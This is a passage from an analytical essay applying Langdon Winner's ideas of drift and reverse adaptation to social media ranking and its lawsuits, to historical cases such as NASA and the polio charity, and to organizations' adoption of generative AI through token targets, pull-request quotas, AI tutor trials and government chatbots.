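The lawsuits against the platforms concern a different harm, compulsive use by children and teenagers, and involve more than ranking. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* reports that the plaintiffs in one case blamed features such as endless scrolling for keeping them hooked.

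In the main verdict, on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. A verdict in New mexico had come the day before, and a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) called it historic. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the Los Angeles jurors awarded $6 million and did not find Zuckerberg credible. They determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies appealed in July, so a higher court may still reverse it.

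A larger case against Meta, brought by more than two dozen American states, went to trial in federal court in August. According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, and Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that Meta agreed during the trial, before any verdict, to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram. The judge approved the deal with 29 states. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when first Meta and then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs.

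The claim that Meta knowingly built an addictive product rests for now on the Los Angeles verdict, which is under appeal, because a settlement is not a finding of wrongdoing. The settlements are relevant to Winner's claim that groups which organize late can win little more than compensation, since the states acted more than a decade late and still won changes to the product as well as a great deal of compensation. Whether those changes came too late will depend on how much they alter the way young people use Instagram.

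### Which parts are drift

Facebook decides how its feed ranks posts, and its staff can measure the effect of a new ranking weight within weeks and change it back. Nobody had that kind of control over how many herders in northern Finland bought snowmobiles.

Some of the effects are therefore knowing commercial choices. Platforms set out to hold people's attention because they sell it to advertisers. If the Los Angeles verdict stands, compulsive use by children also counts as one of these effects. So does what Facebook's angry-face reaction promoted between 2019, when the company's data scientists reported it, and September 2020, when the company stopped counting the reaction. An effect that starts as an accident can become a choice once the people in charge know about it and decide to leave the setting alone.

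The rise in divisive posts during 2018 fits Winner's class of effects that people could have foreseen but did nothing to limit. Some evidence was available beforehand. In 2017 the psychologist William Brady and colleagues published a study of how emotional language helps moral and political messages spread on social media. Later attempts to repeat such findings gave mixed results, so Facebook could not have been certain what would happen. But it was about to reward comments and shares on a site with some two billion users, so it had a clear reason to check what kinds of posts attract comments and shares.

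Only other people's responses count as drift in the full sense. Political parties wrote harsher posts, publishers chased shares, and users followed activists whom the ranking had put in front of them. No company planned these changes or could have undone them alone. Ownership may not have mattered much. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favored right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. This fits Winner's claim that it often makes little difference who is in charge, although one platform is thin evidence for it.

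The experiments measure this part worst, because they change the feeds of a tiny share of users while politicians, publishers and everyone else carry on as before. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for everybody would have a larger effect, since people who post would adapt to it. They may be right, but there is evidence against giving social media most of the blame. American polarization had been rising for decades before Facebook existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it rose most among the groups least likely to use the internet. To find out how much ranking has added, a platform would have to change it for whole regions at once and publish the results.

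## Reverse adaptation: how available means reshape goals

Reverse adaptation changes people's goals, whereas drift produces effects that nobody intended. Facebook's managers first counted comments as a sign of worthwhile conversation. By the time Zuckerberg was weighing a wider fix for divisive posts against the loss of interactions, the count may have become his goal, in which case the ranking system had changed the company's aims as well as its feed.

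Sociologists described such changes long before Winner. They call it goal displacement when people in an organization adopt a rule or procedure as a means and then come to treat it as an end.

### Rules that become ends

Robert Merton gave the best-known account in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A large office works only if its officials behave predictably, so managers demand strict attention to the rules and reward it with steady promotion and a pension. To be safe, they encourage more devotion to the rules than the work needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Officials then come to value the rules themselves rather than their purpose. In a phrase Merton quotes, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value." Officials keep applying the rules in situations nobody foresaw when writing them, and there the habits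 that usually make the office efficient cause it to fail.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. In 1931 officials ruled that he had not met the condition because he had been in Antarctica, even though he was on an American ship and at an American base called Little America. The officials had a reason for this seemingly absurd ruling. Treating the base as American soil would have meant deciding a question of international law over which they had no authority. An outsider can't easily tell whether an official has forgotten a rule's purpose or thinks that bending the rule would do more harm.

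Merton also warns against attributing everything to self-interest. Officials do defend their jobs, but he thinks it may matter more that they identify with their way of life and take pride in their craft, as even pickpockets do. People whose goals have shifted may therefore be sincere, and asking them will not necessarily reveal the shift. Merton does not measure how common such shifts are, and he ends the essay with questions for other researchers.

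The German sociologist Robert Michels had seen something similar in Europe's socialist parties. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that workers need an organization to fight for them, and that the organization needs full-time leaders. These leaders come to depend on the organization for their income and standing. They grow cautious, because a bold move might provoke the government into dissolving the party, and preserving the party replaces revolution as their goal.

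Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes a case at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region. To win over suspicious local interests, the agency's leaders gave much of the farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their allies, who mainly served the better-off farmers. These partners then gained influence over other policies. For instance, the agency gave up its original plan to keep a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

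Winner's idea is closer to Michels and Selznick's accounts of people who change an organization's aims to keep it alive than to Merton's account of officials who cling to a procedure.

### Where Winner's idea came from

There is no direct evidence that Winner took the idea from Merton, though he may seem to have. His notes to the two passages on reverse adaptation repeatedly cite Ellul, and they cite the economist John Kenneth Galbraith on how companies plan, but they do not cite Merton's essay. Winner did know some of Merton's work, since a note elsewhere in the book recommends Merton's study of seventeenth-century English science.

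Winner is also linked to Merton indirectly, through Ellul's *The Technological Society*. According to *Technique and Control*, a recent introduction to Ellul's thought, Merton was one of those who recommended the book to its American publisher. He also wrote its foreword, which describes a civilization "committed to the quest for continually improved means to carelessly examined ends." A Mars Hill Audio commentary on Winner's book compares his definition of reverse adaptation with another passage by Merton, about technique turning ends into means and means into ends. The likeness is plain, and Winner could have found the idea in the foreword, but he could also have found it in Ellul's own writing or in social theory more generally. Merton himself credits the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt and the sociologist Max Weber with earlier versions, and repeats the political scientist Harold Lasswell's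 remark that human beings have an "infinite capacity" for making ends of their means.

So reverse adaptation resembles the earlier idea of goal displacement, whatever Winner had read. But Merton's official grows rigid and ignores a purpose that the organization still officially has, whereas the managers in Winner's examples are inventive. They openly rewrite the purpose and try to persuade the public to adopt the new one.

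### Efficiency as an end in itself

Winner describes reverse adaptation first in the general culture and then in large organizations. People who work inside technical systems have to be fast, accurate and productive. He accepts these standards at work but objects when people also apply them to leisure, friendship and learning, as speed-reading enthusiasts did.

Winner gives a psychological explanation for reverse adaptation and a social one. The psychological explanation comes from Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young Americans in the 1960s. Keniston argued that modern society demands so much self-control and problem-solving that the part of the personality responsible for them comes to dominate the rest, leaving little room for play or fantasy. The social explanation is that institutions arrange decisions so that only questions of method influence them. A hospital board, for example,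 may devote its meeting to the cost and speed of two treatments because it has a table of figures for comparing those, but none for deciding how much a patient's last months at home are worth.

Available means also turn general ends into specific ones. The desire to move about becomes the desire to own a car, and the need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service. Someone who wants telephone service then has a reason to support the cables and exchanges. Winner does not think such a person has made a mistake, but he argues that the general end has dropped out of the discussion, so when traffic gets worse, people debate roads and seldom ask whether they need to travel so far.

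Measurement has a similar effect, because any technique for measuring success picks up some things and misses others. Winner's example is the College Board's entrance examination for American universities. A computer scored it by reading pencil marks, so it could test only what a student could express in such marks in four hours. High-school seniors often spent much of their time practicing for it. By 1976 educators were worried that students could no longer write, and an official of the testing organization said teachers had told the organization that schools would not value writing unless the test required it. In Winner's view, such a measurement becomes "purely self-fulfilling", because education becomes what the test can measure.

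This example is weaker evidence of reverse adaptation than it looks, because teachers who drill students for a test may have changed only their behavior. If they complain that the test ignores writing, as these teachers did, they still value writing and are responding to pressure. Full reverse adaptation would require teachers, or the parents and politicians above them, to conclude that the purpose of education is a good score. Some people surely did, but a fall in writing skills isn't evidence of that, because drilling would lower those skills whether or not anyone's goals had changed.

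The measurement could also be changed. The College Board added a compulsory essay to its main test in 2005, made it optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. Ellul had argued that once people judge everything by efficiency, choosing becomes automatic and a machine could do it. Winner calls this one of the most unsettling arguments in Ellul's book but does not wholly accept it. He says we need not call the spread of technical standards inevitable, though he finds it hard to see how it could be avoided in the long run. The essay's history suggests that people can notice what a measure leaves out and argue about it for decades without finding a measure that satisfies them.

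### How organizations take charge of their own purpose

Winner's theory depends more on the second form of reverse adaptation, in which the people who run a large technical system gain control over the ends it exists to serve. He starts from the size of such systems. Trouble in one part can spread to the rest, and the system also depends on outside things such as fuel, loans and customers. Managers who have committed years of work and huge sums cannot leave these to chance, so they plan ahead and try to control whatever the system needs.

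A system also depends on its purpose, because voters or customers who change their minds about what they want can ruin an investment as surely as a supplier who fails to deliver. Managers therefore have a motive to control the system's purpose, just as they secure its supplies. This is backwards if being rational means fitting means to ends, but if it means making all the parts work smoothly together, controlling the ends is the most rational thing the managers could do.

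Winner concludes that beyond a certain level of technological development, freely chosen and firmly asserted purposes are "a luxury that can no longer be permitted." The earlier steps in his argument do not establish this. They show why managers would like to control a system's purposes, but not that they have the power to, or that the system would fail if they didn't. Winner does call it a hypothesis, and he says that the behavior he describes is not universal and that people sometimes choose the end first and the means afterward. He expects reverse adaptation to become more important as large systems spread.

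### Five patterns

Winner lists five patterns of behavior that fit the hypothesis. All come from American politics and business of the 1960s and 1970s, and several have a later history he could not have known.

In the first pattern, the managers of a system control its markets. Winner takes this from Galbraith, who described how a large company escapes the uncertainty of buying and selling. It can buy its supplier, grow big enough to dictate prices to smaller firms, or sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities in advance. Galbraith's examples include General Motors and U.S. Steel. Winner thought it nostalgic to believe that the market could control such companies. He was too confident. Foreign carmakers took much of General Motors' market over the following decades, and the company went bankrupt in 2009.

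The second is control of the politics that ought to regulate the system. Winner says railroads, oil companies and electricity companies had all gained influence over the agencies that regulated them, and that nobody was surprised when Standard Oil spent millions to fight laws against pollution. He thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could largely write its own instructions. There are exceptions here too. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of air fares and routes, although most of the big airlines, which the old rules had protected from competition, opposed the change.

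Controlling a market or a regulator matters because it weakens the outsiders who could have held the organization to its purpose or given it a different one. Such control does not in itself change anyone's goal. A steel company that buys an iron mine, for example, still makes steel because people want steel.

The third pattern, the search for a new mission to match existing abilities, shows a change of purpose most clearly. After putting men on the Moon, NASA needed something else to do. It proposed a space shuttle, flights to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, colonies on asteroids, and a new kind of short-haul aircraft. Winner observes that the basic argument for all of them was that the country should not break up such a fine team of people and equipment. He sums up the attitude as "Give the system something to do. Anything." Similar reasoning applied to military aircraft. The nation might not have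 needed a particular bomber, but it decided that it did because the manufacturer needed the contract and Los Angeles or Seattle needed the manufacturer.

Winner hypothesizes from these cases that if society regards a system as important, and the system needs a new purpose to survive, society will support that purpose whatever its real value. Evidence could refute this hypothesis, and the record is mixed. President Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972 partly for the aerospace jobs, and Congress rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed with a loan guarantee in 1971. But two of Winner's own examples lost support. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to shut the country's only antimissile base one day after it became fully operational. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, and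 no astronauts went to Mars. Politicians gave these organizations some new work, but much less than they asked for.

In the fourth pattern, an organization creates the needs it serves. Companies use advertising, product design and psychological research to make people want what the factories can currently produce. Winner's examples include automatic garage door openers and extra-dry deodorant.

The fifth is to discover or create a crisis, usually a threat or a shortage. Winner says the Defense Department always had several threats ready, and that whenever interest in new weapons flagged, new intelligence would reveal a "gap" that justified them. The best known was the missile gap, which John F. Kennedy warned of in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Defense officials in each country could justify expansion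 by pointing to the other, which Winner calls a perfect circle. He does not say that officials need to lie, since they have most of the information and can publicize the parts that favor expansion. Outsiders learn of a shortage but are in no position to ask what caused it or whether there is another remedy.

The power companies that advertised luxury appliances during the energy crisis combined the fourth pattern with the fifth, and Winner calls their behavior "double reverse adaptation". They had a financial motive. Regulators generally allowed a private power company to earn a set return on the money it had invested in plant, so extra demand gave it a reason to build more and earn more. The alarm about energy was only partly self-serving, since oil was scarce after the 1973 embargo. But demand for electricity then grew much more slowly than the companies had forecast, and they canceled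 scores of planned power stations. They had exaggerated or misjudged the need, and had failed to create enough new need to make up the difference. This is evidence against the idea that a large company can make people want whatever it sells.

### A charity that outlived its disease

The best-documented test of the third pattern comes from an American charity. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis to fight polio, and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. It had 3,100 local chapters and raised money in small gifts from tens of millions of people, mainly through its March of Dimes campaign. Time's *Medicine*, a 1958 news report, says the foundation raised $560 million in twenty years and spent $34 million on the research that produced Jonas Salk's polio vaccine and other gains.

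Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how O'Connor prepared for the charity's success. In 1951, as Salk began work on his vaccine, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors waiting for his car to become obsolete. He asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the charity's future. The charity could close or use its volunteers, fundraising and research program against another illness.

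In 1954 Glasser had Gallup and a bureau at Columbia University survey the charity's volunteers and the public. The researchers found that it was the strongest health charity in the country and could probably expand into other fields. Glasser then drew up 28 criteria for a new cause. One was that the illness should threaten people in every region and class, because that would suit the way the charity raised money, "the strategy of the small gift and the broad base". The charity's leaders recognized the problems of old age as a huge public health concern but decided against taking them on, partly because O'Connor thought the chapters would not be interested. They turned down mental illness partly because they expected trouble raising money for it and finding useful work for volunteers.

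These decisions closely fit Winner's description, since the charity's leaders had an organization and looked for a purpose to suit it. But Glasser also compiled statistics on illness across the country and paid special attention to problems that national agencies were neglecting. The leaders also wanted an illness on which their knowledge of viruses and childhood disease would be useful, which was as good for future patients as for the charity.

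David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia, published *The Volunteers*, a study of the charity, in 1957, a year before it announced its new causes. He argued that an organization that reaches its goal can adopt a new one instead of closing or merely going through the motions. He called this the succession of goals and thought the charity was well equipped for it. Anderson, in a review also titled *The Volunteers*, notes that the Columbia bureau and Gallup's institute had supported the study. Glasser had hired the same two groups. Their findings may well have been right, but the people deciding whether the charity should continue were relying on research the charity had commissioned. Nobody with equal resources seems to have made the case for closing it.

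In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the charity would become a "flexible force" in health, fighting arthritis, birth defects and other disorders as well as polio. Donations had started to fall after the vaccine succeeded, and they kept falling for about ten years. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to go on paying for that care, but in 1960 he stopped. The charity went on pursuing its new causes while it dropped an obligation to the people it had existed to help. Although money was short, O'Connor still required the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund.

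The public, however, could refuse, and for years it did. In 1964 the charity handed its arthritis work to a reorganized specialist foundation and concentrated on birth defects. In 1965 donations rose for the first time in a decade. The charity is now called the March of Dimes, and March of Dimes' *Our history* credits it with helping to create a regional system of intensive care for newborns and with funding a treatment that helps premature babies breathe. This is the charity's own account, and other organizations might have done as much with the same money. Even so, the charity won donors' support with a clear purpose after they had rejected a vaguer one.

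### When a change of goal is sensible

Winner says that he is "not arguing that there is anything inherently wrong" with reverse adaptation. He should have emphasized this more, because people often have good reasons to fit their ends to their means. Setting a goal without regard to the available means does not make it a better goal if none of them can achieve it. People also discover what they want by finding out what they can do. Someone who takes up the piano to accompany singers, for example, may find that they would rather play alone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in a 1959 article that public officials normally choose ends and means together, because they cannot rank their values in the abstract. They learn how much they care about clean air or cheap power when a policy makes them give up some of one for the other. If he is right, the tool-use model is a poor standard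 for judging anyone, and departing from it is not in itself a fault.

Lindblom's argument works only if people compare the alternatives. NASA's managers could learn from building rockets that exploring Jupiter was possible and worth doing, but not that the country ought to keep their team together, because they had assumed that all along.

A related objection is that human needs always depend on what is available and on what other people have, so it seems unfair to blame modern companies for this. Friedrich Hayek made this point in 1961 in reply to an earlier book by Galbraith. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from the society around them. Nobody would want to read novels if no one had written any, but this doesn't make the desire for them unimportant.

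Winner states the objection himself and calls it "undoubtedly correct". Unlike some Marxist critics, he also refuses to call such needs false. Someone who says they must have a garage door opener really does want one. Winner denies, however, that the need is autonomous, since it exists largely because a company needed people to have it. He adds that companies now stimulate needs more deliberately and with more planning than anyone did in the past.

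The claim about the past is plausible, given the growth of advertising, but it does not show how well the advertising works. The polio charity was among the most skillful fundraisers in America, yet it could not make the public care about arthritis. Some needs also have little to do with persuasion. A family in a suburb without buses would need a car even if it had never seen an advertisement, because of how other people built the suburb.

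Winner's reply is more convincing as a point about justification. Companies and agencies often defend their growth by saying that they are only meeting demand. This defense works only to the extent that the demand arose independently. A power company that has spent years promoting electric heating cannot treat the resulting winter peak as independent of its own actions when it applies to build a power station. Households that rely on electric heating will still be cold without enough power, so the regulator may have to approve the station anyway. But it should also ask whether the company should keep promoting electric heating, and whether insulation would cost less than a new station.

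### How to recognize a case

Most organizations change their goals, and most new goals relate to what the organization can already do, so it is easy to mistake an ordinary change of goals for reverse adaptation. A convincing case should meet three conditions.

1. There was an earlier purpose that people could state without mentioning the system that served it. Preventing polio is such a purpose, but running the March of Dimes is not. The evidence should date from before the change, because people tend to remember their old goals as resembling their present ones.
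2. The people in charge now judge success by a different standard, and they follow it even where it conflicts with the old purpose. This excludes those who put up with a bad measure under pressure. Officers who count destroyed bridges because they have nothing better to count have not changed their goal unless destroyed bridges have become what they want.
3. They adopted the new standard because it suited the equipment, skills or measurements that they already had. Records of the options they rejected are the best evidence, as with the charity's reasons for turning down mental illness.

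The second condition is usually the hardest to establish. A company that sets its staff a target for using AI, for example, may be treating AI use as an end in itself, or it may just want them to practice. To find out, one would have to see what its managers do when meeting the target would lower the quality of the work.

A case that meets all three conditions may still be sensible learning. That depends partly on whether the reasons for the new goal would persuade someone with no stake in the organization's survival. Birth defects were a serious and neglected problem whether or not a polio charity needed work, whereas the argument for keeping the aerospace team together persuades only people who already want to keep it. It also depends on whether outsiders can refuse. The charity's donors could give their money to someone else, and in 1971 Congress could refuse to pay for a supersonic airliner.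 Most customers of a power company in the 1970s had no other supplier, and they had to rely largely on the company for forecasts of the country's electricity needs.

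## How organizations change their goals to fit generative AI

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or other content on request. The software can record every prompt a worker types and every token it processes, so managers can measure how much workers use it. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. By 2026 some companies were setting staff targets in prompts or tokens, which could make using AI a goal in itself.

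### Orders to use AI

In April 2025 the head of Shopify, an e-commerce company, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) cites both as examples of a wider trend. Meta told its staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

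A Meta employee built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. According to a later article in Fortune (2026), they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported it, but Meta also has an official dashboard for software engineers. According to the newsletter article *Tokenmaxxing*, Salesforce went further, requiring its engineers to spend a minimum amount on tokens and showing their usage on a desktop display that updated every fifteen minutes.

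Some workers responded by inflating their token counts. According to HRD, a trade publication for personnel managers, one Amazon employee told the Financial Times that colleagues were using an AI tool just to raise their numbers. Amazon said the numbers would not affect performance reviews, but workers believed managers were looking at them anyway. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflated their usage for fear of being seen to use too little.

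These workers have not changed their goals; they are only putting up with a bad measure. The evidence about their managers is mixed. A minimum spend penalizes an engineer who does the same job with fewer tokens, which makes sense only if the company wants the spending itself or is paying for engineers to practice. But SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reported in June 2026 that the cost of AI had risen without a matching gain in business value. Leddy (2026) reports in *Should AI Usage Be a Standalone Employee Performance Metric?* that by August, rising costs were among the concerns that had made organizations question maximizing AI use. Managers who wanted usage for its own sake would have been less concerned about the cost.

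Managers defend the targets by arguing that most people will not try something new without an incentive. DORA, Google's research program on software teams, accepts that a leaderboard can change how people approach their work, but warns against judging them by a single count of activity. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* describes heavy use as a way for staff to find valuable new applications, though IBM has an interest in this idea because it sells AI. The defense is reasonable if the target is temporary and somebody checks what the practice has produced. It would be weaker if usage became a permanent part of performance reviews, as an analyst quoted by SHRM expects at many companies within a year.

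### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best evidence of what such an order does comes from a mid-sized software company that He and colleagues do not name. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers, asking them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds the changes to the product.

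He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI, and kept rising with further use. He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and may or may not have come from AI. The share of pull requests later reverted (undone) did not rise.

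The number of pull requests can gradually replace useful software as the goal. Nobody knows for months whether a new feature is useful, but the count is available every morning, so managers use it to judge how teams are doing. Teams then prioritize work that adds to the count and neglect work that doesn't, such as finding out whether customers need the feature. Eventually, people spend meetings about whether the product is improving discussing the count instead. Managers often cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

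He and colleagues looked for signs of this and found little. Programmers splitting their work to score more points would have made smaller pull requests, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company therefore probably got more of the kind of code it wanted, although He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

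The increase came at the expense of human review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the company began to approve some changes without waiting for a person. Human review catches mistakes and teaches programmers how their colleagues' code works, but the count of merged pull requests did not measure its decline.

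If the managers decided that people no longer needed to understand the code because they no longer had time to read it, that would be reverse adaptation. He and colleagues do not report the managers' reasons. The steady share of reverts gave the managers some reason to trust the automated checks, though it would not reveal code that works now but will be hard to change later.

The same thing may be happening elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in public AI projects at 224 organizations, human review tends to fall as signs of automation increase. But the gap in review between AI-written and other code disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for the trend.

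### From code written to software used

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures AI's effect on both the code developers write and the software that reaches users. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). In four large app marketplaces, total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

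This might look like code for its own sake, but Demirer and colleagues have a simpler explanation. People still have to review, test and release what AI writes, and more code is a poor substitute for their effort. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate here at 0.25, a low value. Suppose that code and human effort matter equally and that both start at 1. Then

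output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights on code and effort are invented, and the full model has several such stages. Code can therefore grow much faster than releases even if everyone involved still wants useful software.

The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where many of the orders to use AI apply. New apps may need longer to find users, too. Still, the results show that a count of pull requests can be a poor measure of finished software, since pull requests rose to 2.5 times their former level and releases to only 1.3 times. Managers whose goal was still finished software would respond by moving people to the slow stages, while those who had adopted the count as their goal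 would ask for more pull requests. According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer advises roughly the first response.

### Homework and the purpose of a course

Teachers faced a similar problem when chatbots learned to do homework, because a good homework grade no longer showed that a student had understood the material. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week university probability course in which teachers kept their goal but replaced the measure that AI had spoiled. Some students still handed in homework, but staff graded their performance in small-group tutorials instead. Others took the usual course with graded homework, and both groups sat the same exams in class. The tutorial students learned more, although part of the difference may come from time spent in class, because students in the usual course could skip their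 weekly class with a teaching assistant.

Some universities have also adopted a new goal. In *Universities Cannot Run Away from AI*, Jennifer King Rice (2025), provost (chief academic officer) of the University of Maryland, argues that universities should give students the skills to enter an "AI-infused workforce". This goal is defined in terms of AI, and employers' demand for such skills comes partly from orders like Shopify's. But graduates do need jobs, and Rice also wants universities to evaluate AI tools for learning. The new goal would amount to reverse adaptation if universities accepted that students would understand their subjects less well in exchange for gaining AI skills.

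### What the tutor trials counted as success

Researchers reported three randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026, and in all three they judged the tutor by test scores or grades. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 math classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used the Gemini model in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. On tests set by an outside firm, their students gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the true effect could be from almost nothing to nearly twice that. Students who were already good at math gained the most.

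Google also wrote that students' heavy use of the tool carried "just as much promise" as the scores. That is a natural view for the company that makes it, but for a school, heavy use is promising only if students learn from it. The students also used Gemini in lessons their teachers had planned, so the usage figure partly measures how well the teachers followed instructions.

The Tennessee trial shows how use of an AI tutor can become a goal when learning gains are hard to find. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students as they practice on Khan Academy, over two years in 18 middle schools. Students with access gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year in math, roughly what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. The median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and in sessions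 where students made a mistake, they asked it for help only 17% of the time.

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting students to use the tutor. They may be right, but their results don't show that using it would raise achievement much. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat, an education news site. Khan Academy has since made it open automatically, which is a sensible step if it then tests whether students learn more. If it only checks whether they send more messages, it will have replaced the goal of learning with the goal of use.

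Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that Rice asked for a study before the University of Maryland decided whether to give an AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Thirty instructors taught 2,379 students with or without the assistant. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with access.

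Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tool caused the lower grades, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. To lower the average by 0.37 standard deviations, it would have had to lower its users' grades by about 2.5 standard deviations, which is not believable. Differences between the instructors seem a more likely cause, since there were only 30 of them. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether AI tutors do harm.

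Rice and Axel Persaud, an official in the university's technology division, helped write this unflattering paper. A year earlier, Persaud had told The Diamondback (2025), the student newspaper, about new features meant to increase adoption of the university's general chatbot. But Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university was still holding back the study assistant in October.

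In a larger trial, published in November as *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) invited instructors to design AI aids for their own classes. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, but student satisfaction and engagement did not measurably change. A university that judged the aids by satisfaction and engagement would have missed the benefit. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' freedom to design the aids, but they did not compare the aids with a tool imposed on instructors.

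### Two government decisions

In January 2026 the news organization ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini. According to meeting notes it obtained, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that the department needed rules that were good enough, not perfect or even very good. He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules govern aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying dangerous chemicals.

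Zerzan appeared to be lowering the standard for a rule to one that a model could meet quickly. But the administration may have wanted many rules quickly anyway, and Gemini may just have been a convenient way to get them. A remark at a meeting also does not show what the department will accept when officials check a draft.

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners follow the law. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that the chatbot was telling employers they could take their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. Mayor Eric Adams defended it and kept it online. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down because it was unusable and cost too much. The change of mayor evidently mattered here, although Winner thought that who is in charge of a system often makes little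 difference. The decision was easy because the city had not come to depend on the chatbot.

### Which cases are reverse adaptation?

None of these cases fully meets the three conditions for reverse adaptation, in which people replace an earlier purpose with a standard that suits the means they have.

| Case | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules drafted with Gemini | Closest to clear | An official openly lowered the standard, but perhaps not because of the tool |
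| Minimum token spending | Doubtful | The company may have been paying for practice |
| Doubling pull requests | Doubtful | The added code looks real, but nobody measured its value |
| Khanmigo's redesign | Doubtful | More use could be a step toward more learning |
| Graded tutorials | Contrary | Teachers changed the assignment to protect the goal |
| Maryland's study assistant | Contrary | The university tested it against grades and held it back |
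| New York's chatbot | Contrary | A new mayor rejected it for failing, though only after two years |

Managers can also argue, sometimes correctly, that new means reveal worthwhile new ends. In eight of the classes that Li and colleagues studied, students practiced by questioning people and organizations simulated by AI. Few teachers could have arranged this before, and it is a good exercise for reasons that would persuade someone with no interest in AI. The unnamed software company is a less certain example. Its managers, many of whom had written little code, made about 86% more pull requests after they adopted AI. They may have enjoyed returning to programming, but the company was short of code reviewers, and they might have been more useful in that role.

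## The technological imperative: how one technology requires others

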